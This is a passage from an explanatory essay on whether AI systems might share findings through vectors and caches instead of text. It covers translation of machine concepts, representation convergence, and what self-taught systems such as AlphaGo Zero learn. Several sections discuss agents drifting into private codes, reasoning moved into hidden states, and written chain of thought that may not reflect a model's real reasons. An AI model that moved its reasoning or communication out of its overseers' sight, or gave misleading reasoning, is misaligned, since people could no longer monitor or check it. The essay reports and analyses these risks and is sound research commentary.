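*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of the same model can read one another's caches directly because each number means the same thing in every copy. The copies must also track the order of tokens in the same way, according to *Agent Primitives* (2026). Even then, the exchange can fail. When Cheng and colleagues tried LatentMAS with a small model from Meta's Llama family, the receiving copy could not use the sending copy's cache.

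Models fine-tuned, or trained further, from the same base model can sometimes share caches too. Fu and colleagues describe a system called DroidSpeak that does this to save computing by not processing the same text twice.

Unrelated models need a trained converter, which must match their vocabularies and layers as well as their vectors. How well it can work depends on how similarly the two models represent the world. C2C's converters can be large, and they require both models to have processed the same text, which agents with different jobs usually haven't. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) introduces a converter that sends a summary of the information the receiver doesn't already have. In the paper's early experiments, a 13-megabyte version could be more accurate than a 956-megabyte C2C converter when the models had processed the same text. When they had processed different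 texts, it was 8.5 times as fast as communicating by text.

If converters become this easy to train, laboratories will have less need for a common format to connect their own models. Connecting models from rival companies would still be difficult, because training a converter requires access to the internal vectors of both models, and companies that sell the use of a closed model generally provide only its output. Fu and colleagues also say that extending their method to many models remains an open problem.

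### From benchmark answers to scientific findings

None of these experiments involved a scientific discovery. The models answered questions whose answers people already knew, and the researchers checked their final written answers. The test closest to research was GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B scored 45.5% on it, against 43.4% for agents that exchanged text, a difference of about four questions. A model can score well on such a test without forming a new concept, let alone one that it could pass on only as a vector.

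A scientific community would also need to keep its findings usable over time. In a test closer to science, one group of agents would discover a rule from experiments and save it as vectors, and a year later a different model would use those vectors to design a new experiment. Researchers could compare the result with what the model designs from a written report, and from vectors saved from an unrelated discovery. If the vectors worked and the report didn't, that would be evidence that text leaves out something scientifically useful.

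Existing teams of research agents use language at least to communicate with people. Jedlička describes Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, in which several agents criticise and improve one another's proposals. People can give these systems tasks in natural language and still supervise them.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, imagine AI agents sharing discoveries based on new kinds of mathematics that they could not explain to people. They say that trying to make such discoveries understandable to humans might then only slow progress. They call this a provocative possibility and give no example. Because people might struggle to recognise such a discovery, they suggest measuring how much it compresses or simplifies predictions. Such a measure could show that a discovery was useful before anyone understood it.

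### Agents that drifted from English

Agents can become hard to follow even if they exchange only words. In 2017 Mike Lewis and his colleagues at Facebook trained two agents to bargain over books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiators. When reinforcement learning then updated both agents at once, their messages drifted away from human language, because the reward depended only on the deal. The researchers prevented this by keeping one agent fixed while they trained the other.

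A translation experiment in 2019 showed the drift more clearly. Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela had one agent translate French into English and another translate that English into German. When they rewarded the pair for good German, the German improved, but the intermediate English became worse as English. Also training the first agent to write natural sentences that matched pictures reduced the problem. The nonsense prompts that Friston and colleagues described arose in much the same way, since nothing rewarded the agents for writing prompts that people could read.

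Other researchers let agents invent a code from scratch in games where one agent had to tell another which picture it was looking at. They also learned to distinguish messages that contain information from those the partner uses. Zhang and Emu describe 2019 work by Ryan Lowe and colleagues showing that an agent's messages could reflect what it had seen even when its partner ignored them, and that popular measures of communication failed to detect this. An invented code therefore doesn't prove that the agents have communicated.

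The same caution applies to Carter's example of agents on the social network Moltbook that reportedly abandoned English. In the older experiments, training changed the agents' weights to earn a reward. A language model's weights don't change as it posts messages, so that kind of drift can't have happened on Moltbook itself. The agents could have agreed on a code during a conversation, or their owners could have told them to use one, and nobody could tell which happened from the posts alone. A post in English proposing a private language also wouldn't show that any agent went on to use it. Testing whether a code helped would require comparing how well agents did a task with the code, with English and with scrambled messages.

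Even a successful code would be less private than a cache. Anyone could save the messages, see what the agents did after each one, and ask a model that had taken part to translate them. People could not yet read this external representation, but it would give them more to work with than a list of activations.

### Why written reasoning is still readable

Reinforcement learning now shapes the written reasoning of leading models. In principle, this reasoning could drift from ordinary English as the bargaining agents' messages did, because a model can be rewarded for the right answer even if the steps before it are not in good English. The reasoning starts out readable because models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers can then keep it readable by training on clear examples and rewarding clear language.

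In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, often mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to read. DeepSeek first trained the next version, R1, on readable examples, then added a reward for keeping to one language. The reasoning became easier to follow, but the language reward slightly lowered performance.

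Developers also have a financial reason to change how models reason, since every token costs money and a model may write thousands of them to answer one question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe mention several methods for training models to use fewer. A shorter chain of thought can be clearer, but a model trained hard enough for brevity might use shorthand that outsiders can't follow. Replacing the words with hidden states would shorten the text further and make the reasoning even harder to follow.

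Written reasoning can also mislead people who can read it easily. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite evidence that a model's written steps do not always reflect how it reached its answer. A scientist who read a plausible chain of thought might think she knew why the system had proposed a drug when the real reasons were elsewhere in its activations. Still, the written steps give her claims she can check, and they often help her notice mistakes. For this reason, Tomek Korbak and colleagues called on developers in 2025 to preserve reasoning that people can monitor.

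Developers would currently give up little by keeping AI reasoning in text. Hidden-state reasoning saves tokens in small models, but it has not consistently beaten written reasoning, and these experiments have not shown it working at the scale of a leading model. If reinforcement learning began to improve it as much as it has improved written reasoning, a laboratory that insisted on text might have slower or weaker systems than its rivals.

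## Can the concepts of one kind of mind be translated for another?

If AI systems came to reason and share findings in vectors, people would need a translation to use those findings. Software might convert a vector into English, but only if English already had words for what the vector represents or people could learn new ones. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about a similar translation problem between human scientists who hold different theories.

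### Learning a theory without translating it

Thomas Kuhn discovered the problem in the 1940s, as a graduate student in physics, when he found passages in Aristotle that seemed nonsensical. They made sense once he understood that Aristotle's word for "motion" covered growth, decay and other kinds of change as well as change of place, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. In 1962 Kuhn described theories whose concepts differ in this way as incommensurable. He took the word from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both.

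Kuhn later traced the difficulty to the way theories sort things into kinds. Ptolemy's planets circle the Earth and include the sun but not the Earth itself, while Copernicus's circle the sun and include the Earth. "Planets orbit the sun" is incoherent in Ptolemy's vocabulary because the sun would have to orbit itself. Kuhn held that adding Copernicus's kind to Ptolemy's vocabulary can't fix this, because two kinds in one theory can overlap only if one includes the other, as mammals include dogs. The two kinds of planet overlap, but neither includes the other.

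Kuhn therefore called such statements untranslatable, but he thought people could still learn to understand them. A historian can learn Aristotle's physics as a second language and keep its terms separate from modern ones. Scientists can also compare incommensurable theories. So a finding that is untranslatable in Kuhn's sense may still be expressible in a statement that people could learn to use. His cases suggest that people may have to study a machine's concepts for years rather than translate them term by term. They can't establish that the study would succeed, because they involve only humans learning the concepts of other humans.

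### Davidson's argument against untranslatable concepts

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1973) doubted that anyone could make sense of a completely untranslatable set of concepts, and asked how people would know that they had found one. To work out what a stranger's words mean, you need some idea of what the stranger believes, but you learn most of those beliefs from the words. Davidson proposed starting from the assumption that the stranger is right about most things. Suppose a friend with good eyesight and a clear view points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar sailing boat with one mast in a different position. You'll probably conclude that he uses the word differently, not that he has misjudged where the mast is.

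If this method failed completely, you would have no grounds for calling the stranger's noises a language. If it mostly worked, you could describe the remaining differences in your own words and treat them as differences in belief rather than in concepts. Davidson also argued that a conceptual scheme different from ours would have to be "largely true but not translatable", and that people don't understand truth in a language apart from translation. For example, an English speaker would explain that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of that sentence.

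Davidson considered whether an interpreter could help. Suppose people can translate Saturnian into English, and a Saturnian says that she can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asked how people would know that she was translating at all. Zenil and colleagues suggest that one AI system could translate another's findings, and much the same doubt would arise if the translator reported that some of them had no English equivalent. But people could test the translator without understanding what it had read. They could give it the wrong message, as Cheng and colleagues did with caches, and see whether it did worse at a task.

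*In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey, 1990) replies that Davidson attacked a more extreme claim than Kuhn's. Kuhn claimed only that small groups of technical terms fail to translate between two theories. The scientists who use them still share everyday language and most of their scientific vocabulary. A historian can therefore explain in English why a term from one theory has no equivalent in the other, without contradicting herself.

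Sankey also denied that understanding requires translation. Children learn a first language with nothing to translate it into, and bilingual people don't translate as they talk. People can recognise a code before they break it. Sankey thought that assuming a speaker is mostly right was a poor rule for interpreting scientific theories, since many past theories were profoundly mistaken. Even if nobody could test whether something was an untranslatable language, such a language could still exist.

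AI systems also weaken Davidson's argument because their predictions provide evidence that doesn't depend on interpreting them. If a network forecasts rain in Leeds at three o'clock, anybody there can check. If its forecasts are good, its activations must contain information about the weather, whether or not anyone can say what each vector represents. But Davidson's point about partial failure still applies. People can identify the puzzling part of the network only because they share its terms for places, times and rainfall.

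### Scientists with different bodies

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher considered minds more distant than Aristotle's. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he argues that science is an interaction between nature and its investigators, so it depends on their bodies and societies as well as on nature. *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* likewise rejects the argument that one world must produce one science. Aliens would study the same world but might ask different questions and use different concepts. For example, a species that lived in dark water and sensed electric fields might have a detailed theory of currents long before it had any astronomy.

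Rescher presumes that people could not reach such a science from their present position, and he says the same of human science in the remote future. That comparison gives some reason for hope. Isaac Newton could not have understood a paper on quantum mechanics, but physics students can today, because generations of teachers and textbook writers worked out an order in which to learn the ideas.

Optimists often expect mathematics to make translation easier, as in Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, where aliens send a message that begins with prime numbers and people soon decode the rest. Simons (2021), in *A philosophy of first contact*, objects that there is a large gap between prime numbers and ordinary conversation. Simons prefers the novels of Stanisław Lem, who mocked what he called the "myth of our cognitive universality". In Lem's *His Master's Voice*, scientists study a signal from space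 but never establish that it is a message. Simons concludes that people who meet something truly new may lack the right questions as well as the answers.

Sometimes there may be no theory to translate. Whiteson and Warner point out in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* that blacksmiths learned to make good swords by trial and error, without knowing what happened inside the metal. Aliens might build starships the same way. An AI system could learn a reliable procedure for making a drug without forming any general idea of why it works, and its developers would then find no explanation in its activations.

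Today's AI systems are much less foreign than the aliens Rescher and Lem imagined. They learn from human writing and from measurements people chose to make, which may give them many human concepts from the start.

### A theorem about translation

Philosophers have mostly argued from examples, but there is also a mathematical result. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two minds, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but represent the world with different latent variables, which are internal variables that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's variables determine hers, whichever variables he uses.

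Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. If 700 of the morning flips are heads, Alice and Bob will both expect about 700 heads in the afternoon. But if they already know that the chance of heads is exactly 0.7, the morning's flips give them no further information about the afternoon's. The bias therefore mediates between the batches, meaning that they are independent given its value: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), where X₁ and X₂ are the batches and Λ is the bias.

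A variable is redundant if either batch alone reveals it. The side that the coin favours is nearly redundant, because Alice could infer it from the majority of the morning's flips and Bob from the majority of the afternoon's, and they would almost always agree.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that mediates between two parts of the data determines any variable that is redundant across them. The proof is short if the redundancy is perfect, meaning that either part alone is enough to determine the redundant variable. Suppose that, once the mediating variable is fixed, the redundant variable could still be "heads" with probability p or "tails" with probability 1 − p. The two parts are independent given the mediating variable, so the first gives "heads" while the second gives "tails" with probability p(1 − p). But perfect redundancy means that the two parts never disagree, so p(1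 − p) must be zero. Then p is either 0 or 1, so the mediating variable determines the redundant one.

This holds however strange Bob's variable is. He might represent the coin by a list of 4,000 numbers that Alice can't interpret. If those numbers account for the whole connection between the morning and the afternoon, somebody could in principle calculate from them which side the coin favours.

Real redundancy is imperfect, because a nearly fair coin can produce more heads in the morning and more tails in the afternoon. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits of uncertainty, where one flip of a fair coin has 1 bit. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, a person who has seen one batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Most of that comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias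 has at most about twice as much uncertainty about the majority, or 0.12 bits. (The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, so the guarantee is cautious.)

A variable that both mediates and is redundant is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. A thermometer gives the same reading in every region, so temperature is redundant. Once you know the temperature, the positions and speeds of molecules in one region tell you almost nothing about those in a distant region, so temperature also mediates. By the theorem, any two natural latents for the same regions determine each other. An AI system with a natural latent for this gas must therefore have a variable equivalent to temperature, even if its developers have never found it in its activations.

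Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the morning's flips themselves as his variable, because once he knows them, he learns nothing more about the afternoon from seeing them again. For the guarantee to hold, he would have to be able to calculate Alice's variable from the morning's flips alone. He could equally have used the afternoon's flips, so her variable must be redundant, meaning that it can be calculated from either set of flips alone.

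Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether a concept is likely to survive a scientific revolution. If a concept is a natural latent for two parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly, any new theory that fully explains the connection between those parts must contain enough information to recover the concept. This responds to Carter's worry about machines that replace concepts every few months, since some of the old concepts could still be recovered from the new ones.

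### Where the theorem doesn't apply

Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose there is only one flip in the morning and one in the afternoon. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two flips match two-thirds of the time, so they are related. But every combination of heads and tails is possible, so nothing can be learned with certainty from either flip alone. Bob could use the morning's flip as his variable, and Alice could never recover the bias from it. Much scientific evidence resembles these single flips more than the long batches, because each observation is only weak evidence of its cause.

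The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts, agree on where to divide them, and each have variables that explain the whole connection between the parts. These assumptions are most doubtful where a machine has discovered something new. Suppose an AI system can predict which patients will respond to a drug, but doctors can't. The doctors don't make the same predictions as the system, and their concepts don't explain everything that links a patient's genes to the response. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the doctors' existing concepts are enough to reconstruct the system's concept.

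If the system's concept is a natural latent, the doctors could still calculate it from their own data, because either part of the data reveals it. But they might not know how, and the calculation might be too long for anyone to learn from. Similarly, a large number determines its prime factors, but nobody has a practical way to find them for numbers of several hundred digits. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that minds with translatable concepts still have to work hard to match up their words. Their theorem is therefore better evidence that translations exist than that people will find them.

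### Signs that networks converge

Some evidence indicates that different minds often form the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, which would be impossible unless they had already narrowed down what a word might mean. Engineers can also merge neural networks or graft parts of one onto another, which suggests that the networks represent much of the world in similar ways.

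In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that this similarity increases as models improve. They hypothesized that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that appearances are shadows of a deeper reality.

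Huh and his co-authors tested this by comparing how models group the same items. For each picture in a set of about a thousand captioned pictures, they found the ten other pictures whose vectors were closest to it in an image model, then the ten captions whose vectors were closest to its caption in a language model. If two of those captions belong to pictures on the first list, the score for that picture is 0.2. Better language models tended to match image models more closely. The highest average score was about 0.16, well above the 0.01 expected by chance but far below a perfect 1. The researchers left open whether the gap below 1 was noise or a real difference.

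Later work has supported part of the hypothesis. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell University trained software to translate between the vectors that different models use to summarise texts, without showing it any text in both forms. This could work only if the models arranged their vectors in similar patterns. But Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić have challenged the claim of overall convergence. Some measures of similarity rise simply because larger models have longer vectors. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evidence for overall convergence became much weaker once the three researchers corrected for model size. The models still tended to place the same items close together.

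If AI systems and people agree only about which things are most alike, their concepts may be like two maps of a city that show the same streets in each district but put the districts in different places. People may easily recognise that a system has grouped certain storms together, but not see how it relates storms to droughts or ocean currents, and scientific theories mostly concern those larger relations.

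Even if machines converge on the same concepts, people also may not be able to understand them. Pierucci and colleagues note that two separately trained models could learn the same distinction without people having an adequate description of it. They also mention a more hopeful hypothesis, that the features networks share are especially likely to match activity in human brains. Researchers have mostly compared models on familiar pictures and texts, so it remains unclear how models would represent phenomena for which people have no concepts yet.

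### Distinctions without a human name

Pierucci and colleagues propose that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call such distinctions xeno-representations, from the Greek word for "foreign". They explain how researchers could study one if it existed, but they don't claim to have found one.

Locating a representation is different from interpreting it. Researchers have found a direction in some models' activations that is associated with refusing requests. Removing it made the models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. The researchers knew what to call the direction because they had started by looking for refusals. But they could have located another direction, measured when it was active and used it to change the models' behaviour without knowing what it represented.

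Most methods for studying networks begin with a human label. To find a network's representation of truth, for instance, a researcher gives it sentences that people have labelled true or false. Such searches have found many human concepts, including a circular arrangement for the days of the week. But they can't show what proportion of a model's distinctions are human ones, just as looking up only English words in an English-Russian dictionary won't show which Russian words have no English equivalent.

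Russian requires speakers to distinguish lighter blue, *goluboy*, from darker blue, *siniy*, while English has "blue" for both. Pierucci and colleagues use this example to separate having a word for something from having a representation of it. English speakers can see the difference and quickly learn the Russian words, so the lack of a word is poor evidence of a xeno-representation.

They also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. You could list every finite description in order of length, so there are only as many descriptions as whole numbers. If activations could take any value on a continuous scale, there would be more ways to divide them into two groups than there are whole numbers, so most of these divisions would have no description.

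This argument is weak when applied to real models. A real model is a finite file, so any distinction it draws has a finite description, such as "the inputs for which this program makes unit 512 exceed 3". That description is exact, but nobody could use it to think about the weather. We don't know whether a shorter and more useful description exists, and we can't find out by counting. Pierucci and colleagues themselves treat the existence of xeno-representations in trained models as an experimental question.

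Researchers can train software to describe a model's activations in ordinary language, then reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The accuracy of the reconstruction indicates how much information the description preserved. If reconstruction was consistently poor for a part of the model that strongly affected behaviour, that part would be a good candidate for a xeno-representation, although better software might still describe it. An accurate reconstruction wouldn't prove that people could understand the description, because the two halves of the software might have developed a private code, as the French-to-German agents did when their English deteriorated.

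### Many ways to compress the world

Wolfram's work on computation gives a more general reason to expect foreign concepts. He argues that even computationally irreducible systems, which have no overall shortcut for predicting their behavior, contain infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", or aspects that take much less work to predict. Human science has explored some of these pockets, and machines may find others.

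A network's design partly determines which regularities it finds. In one experiment, Wolfram trained small networks on part of a wave and had them continue it. They reproduced the part they were trained on, but most of their continuations were wrong, and the shape of the error depended on the simple function that each unit applied to its inputs. Wolfram concludes that every model has assumptions. He also displays the activations of an image-recognition network halfway through identifying a cat. They may contain a definite signature of cats that scientists have no name for.

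Two accurate summaries of the same thing can also leave out different information. You can reduce a recording of a song to its lyrics or to its melody, and neither lets you work out the other. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only variables that account for the whole connection between the same two parts of the data. If people and a machine have studied different aspects of nature, the theorem gives no reason to expect people's existing concepts to be enough to express the machine's.

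Wolfram thinks that most regularities in the space of all possible computations fall between human concepts, in what he calls "interconcept space". But scientists study storms, proteins and diseases rather than problems drawn at random from that space, and they ask AI systems about the features that matter to them. Wolfram suggests that this may partly explain AlphaFold's success, since biologists judge it largely by whether it gets a protein's recognisable features right.

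Wolfram's work on logic also suggests that some human concepts are less arbitrary than they look. When he listed the theorems of basic logic from simplest to most complex, a computer could derive most of them from earlier ones. The few it couldn't derive were almost exactly the ones that textbooks name, so a machine that had never seen a textbook could have picked out nearly the same theorems. But basic logic is unusually tidy, and he expects human choice and history to matter more in other subjects.

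Even where a machine's discovery lies far from existing concepts, he leaves open the possibility that people could understand it. He thinks the best hope is that AI will know enough about people to suggest a manageable series of new concepts for them to learn, much as researchers have extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero for grandmasters to study. Whether that works depends largely on how many concepts lie between what people already know and the discovery. A student could learn 20 new concepts in a university course, but learning 10,000, one after another, would take her more than 27 years at one a day.

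## What training data does to the concepts AI systems form

What a machine learned from partly determines how many new concepts people would need to follow its discoveries. Most AI systems that do research today learned from human writing, so they started with human concepts. But a system can also learn by practising against a checker, such as the rules of a game it plays against itself, or from raw measurements, such as video, that come without human descriptions.

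The main views about the future of AI science lead to different expectations for each source.

| What the system learns from | If AI science becomes unreadable | If shared records keep science common | If results outrun understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | Systems start with human concepts and drop them when they get in the way | Systems keep human concepts and report their findings in them | People can read the findings but can't explain them fast enough |
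| Practice against a checker | Systems form concepts that people can't follow | Systems rediscover many human concepts, and people learn the rest from their moves or proofs | Moves win and proofs pass, but often nobody can say why |
| Raw measurements | Systems build a rival theory in foreign variables | Systems find variables that people can convert into familiar ones | Systems predict accurately without any theory |

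### Go without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, first learned to imitate human players and then improved by playing itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and random moves. For each position, its neural network gives every possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search program uses these numbers to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations before each move, and usually picks better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the moves the search selected and the actual winners of the games, which makes the next round of search stronger.

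Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero, after only three days of training, won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. That score exaggerates the benefit of doing without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two changes to the design each added about 600 Elo points, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent, since it used the same design and training method but started from human games and had some hand-written features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11.

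Although AlphaGo Zero taught itself, it still played much like a person. The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to predict moves in human games. In positions from professional games, that network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time. AlphaGo Zero's network matched it 49.0% of the time after three days of training, and a larger version matched it 51.3% of the time after 40 days. A position often allows more than 200 legal moves, so random choices would match less than 1% of the time. AlphaGo Zero was also better than the network trained on human games at predicting who would win professional games, with an average squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. Predicting even odds for every game would give an error of 0.25.

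During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what Go players had worked out over thousands of years. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence and could identify which groups of stones would survive. It found corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and at 47 hours the one it played most often was among these, though it later switched to a previously unknown variation. It was surprisingly late to learn about ladders, in which one player chases a line of stones across the board. Human beginners learn about them early, perhaps because a teacher can explain the pattern in a sentence.

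As with searches for human concepts in language models, the researchers might have missed a pattern that AlphaGo Zero used constantly but no player had named. The agreement on moves is better evidence because it can be measured without naming any patterns. It suggests that the rules of Go lead any strong player to many of the same choices.

DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself shogi, or Japanese chess, in a similar way, and its play there seems to have been stranger. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* quotes a follower of the game who found some of the results "utterly impenetrable". AlphaZero ignored the known openings, and in some games it moved its king into the middle of the board, then back to a corner, and won. This is one person's reaction, but he could follow every move well enough to say which principles it broke, even though he didn't understand the reason for it.

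Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, said the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge" and hoped to apply similar techniques to protein folding and new materials. But AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had determined by experiment. Language models that practise against a checker usually start from human writing too, so AlphaGo Zero relied less on human data than most AI systems now doing research.

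### Variables from a video camera

Even AlphaGo Zero learned within rules that people had written. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a system had to work out from video alone which quantities describe a moving object. A physicist can describe a swinging pendulum completely with two variables, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. A single frame of a small colour video contains 49,152 numbers but doesn't show how fast the angle is changing.

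Chen and his team at Columbia University trained a network to compress two consecutive video frames into a shorter vector and predict the next two frames. They then estimated how many independent variables the vectors contained from how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. If the points lie along a line, doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in general it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ, where d is the number of variables. They trained a second network to compress each vector into that many numbers and reconstruct it from them. They called these numbers neural state variables.

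A double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the first, needs four variables, and the program estimated 4.7 (Columbia Engineering, 2022). The researchers used a little physics in rounding such estimates to the nearest even number, since positions and velocities come in pairs. The program also estimated 8 variables for a lava lamp, 8 for an inflatable "air dancer" outside a car lot and 24 for a fire, all systems whose variables nobody knew.

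Two of the four variables the program found for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of its arms. The other two matched nothing the researchers tried, including velocities, energies and various combinations. When they restarted the program, it found four different variables. Columbia Engineering announced this as the discovery of "alternative physics", and the roboticist Hod Lipson, who led the laboratory, compared it with asking whether intelligent aliens would have found the same laws.

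But a variable can look unfamiliar without describing anything new. Suppose a program describes a pendulum by a = θ + ω and b = θ − ω, where θ is the angle and ω is the speed of rotation, in suitable units. Neither a nor b matches anything in a textbook, yet θ = (a + b)/2 and ω = (a − b)/2. Similarly, Chen and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the familiar quantities from the neural state variables. For the double pendulum, it recovered the arms' angles with errors of about 10 degrees and their speeds with errors of 88 and 127 degrees per second. The translation was rough and required a network rather than a formula, but the neural state variables evidently contained much of the familiar information. They also changed with every restart, which suggests that many of their peculiarities were accidents of training.

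The alternative physics also had no laws. The program found state variables, which are the quantities a law would relate, but it made its forecasts with a neural network rather than an equation. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) reports that variables found this way trace disorganised paths as a system moves, and that requiring smoothness during training makes them more coherent. Researchers can therefore make a machine's variables easier to study without choosing them in advance.

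The video study weakens one argument for expecting unreadable science, that short descriptions benefit only people. When the program predicted far ahead, forecasts that passed through the four variables at each step stayed recognisable for longer than those that used 64 or 8,192 numbers, which soon turned into blurs or blank backgrounds. The short description was less accurate for a single step, so the best results came from alternating between short and long descriptions. A machine that had to forecast far ahead would therefore benefit from finding a few good variables, whether or not people needed to read them.

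### Orbits without a law of gravity

Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but only Newton's theory explained why. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network would also get from prediction to explanation. The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a model with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error).

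The researchers then trained the model a little further to calculate the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. Even with 1% of the correct forces as examples, the model did badly on our own solar system. Next, they used 10,000 simulated solar systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted the model's answers. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. With a control model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

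If the model had found a rival theory of gravity, it should have given the same formula for every sample, even if that formula looked odd to a physicist. Vafa and colleagues conclude from the five different formulas that the model had learned piecemeal rules that predicted orbits but failed elsewhere. If they are right, the model had no theory of gravity to translate into human terms.

The test was hard for the model, though, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. The model had little chance to learn that mass from orbits, while the control received it directly. This can't fully explain the result, since three of the five formulas omit distance, which the model could easily have worked out from the positions. A model might also use a quantity other than force, as physicists do when they calculate orbits from energy. To allow for this, the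 researchers tried 100 other quantities, and the model often gave similar answers for very different situations. But all of these were simple functions of Newton's variables, so the test would still have put a model at a disadvantage if it had a theory that used different variables.

The researchers found a clearer pattern in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces. They trained models on lists of moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The models often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves exactly right. They had learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict a legal move, because training had rewarded nothing else. People can understand grouping positions by their legal next moves once somebody points it out, even though no player would choose to group them that way.

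Human assumptions can make a network more likely to find a human law. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits after its designers built in his laws of motion. So a network that misses a human law may have a different theory, a different description of the same theory, or no theory. To tell these apart, researchers can check whether the network applies the same rule consistently to new tasks and whether they can calculate the familiar quantities from its variables. The orbit model failed the first check, and the video system did moderately well on the second.

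### Ideas that people would have missed

Developers can also push a system that learns from human writing away from human habits. James Evans, who wants them to build "cognitive aliens", had already tried a version of this with Jamshid Sourati in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (Sourati and Evans, 2021). They first predicted what human scientists would discover. They linked researchers to the topics of their papers and used random walks along these links to estimate which ideas a researcher could easily reach from experience. Adding this information roughly doubled their precision in predicting discoveries about energy-related materials, and improved it by 43% for new uses of existing drugs and by 260% for COVID-19 vaccine candidates.

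They then reversed the goal and looked for promising hypotheses that scientists were unlikely to think of, which they called "alien". But a prediction that a known drug might treat a certain disease is still one readable line, even if few people would have proposed it.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to research on language models. They broke 16,068 papers into short statements of method and grouped these into 273 recurring ideas, which they called atoms. One model learned which atoms plausibly belong together in a paper, and another learned which combinations authors in the field were well placed to propose, given their past papers. The team then scored all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms to find coherent ones that few authors were likely to think of. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write up the best 300 as proposals.

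One proposal would train a model on puzzles in an invented language with a formal grammar, where the right answer is always known, and then train it further on its own correct solutions. To test whether the model's explanations are honest, researchers would remove any step that an explanation identifies as decisive and see whether the answer changes. Another proposal treats a chatbot's personality as a set of adjustable settings, tunes them mathematically and checks the result with the questionnaires psychologists give to people. Researchers can easily understand both proposals, even if they doubt that either would work.

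The alien method's proposals were more varied than the language models' own. When Claude and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose sets of atoms one at a time, their 300 ideas amounted to about 57 and 97 distinct ones, respectively, compared with 225 for the alien method. Claude reached 198 when it could see everything it had already proposed, so part of its repetition came from how the researchers prompted it. Ten people with postgraduate training rated a small sample for overall quality, and the alien ideas and Claude's both averaged 4.03. Random combinations averaged 3.75, so the ratings don't show that careful selection matters much. Most of the other evidence on quality comes from AI judges. Two of the researchers also co-founded a company that develops tools of this kind.

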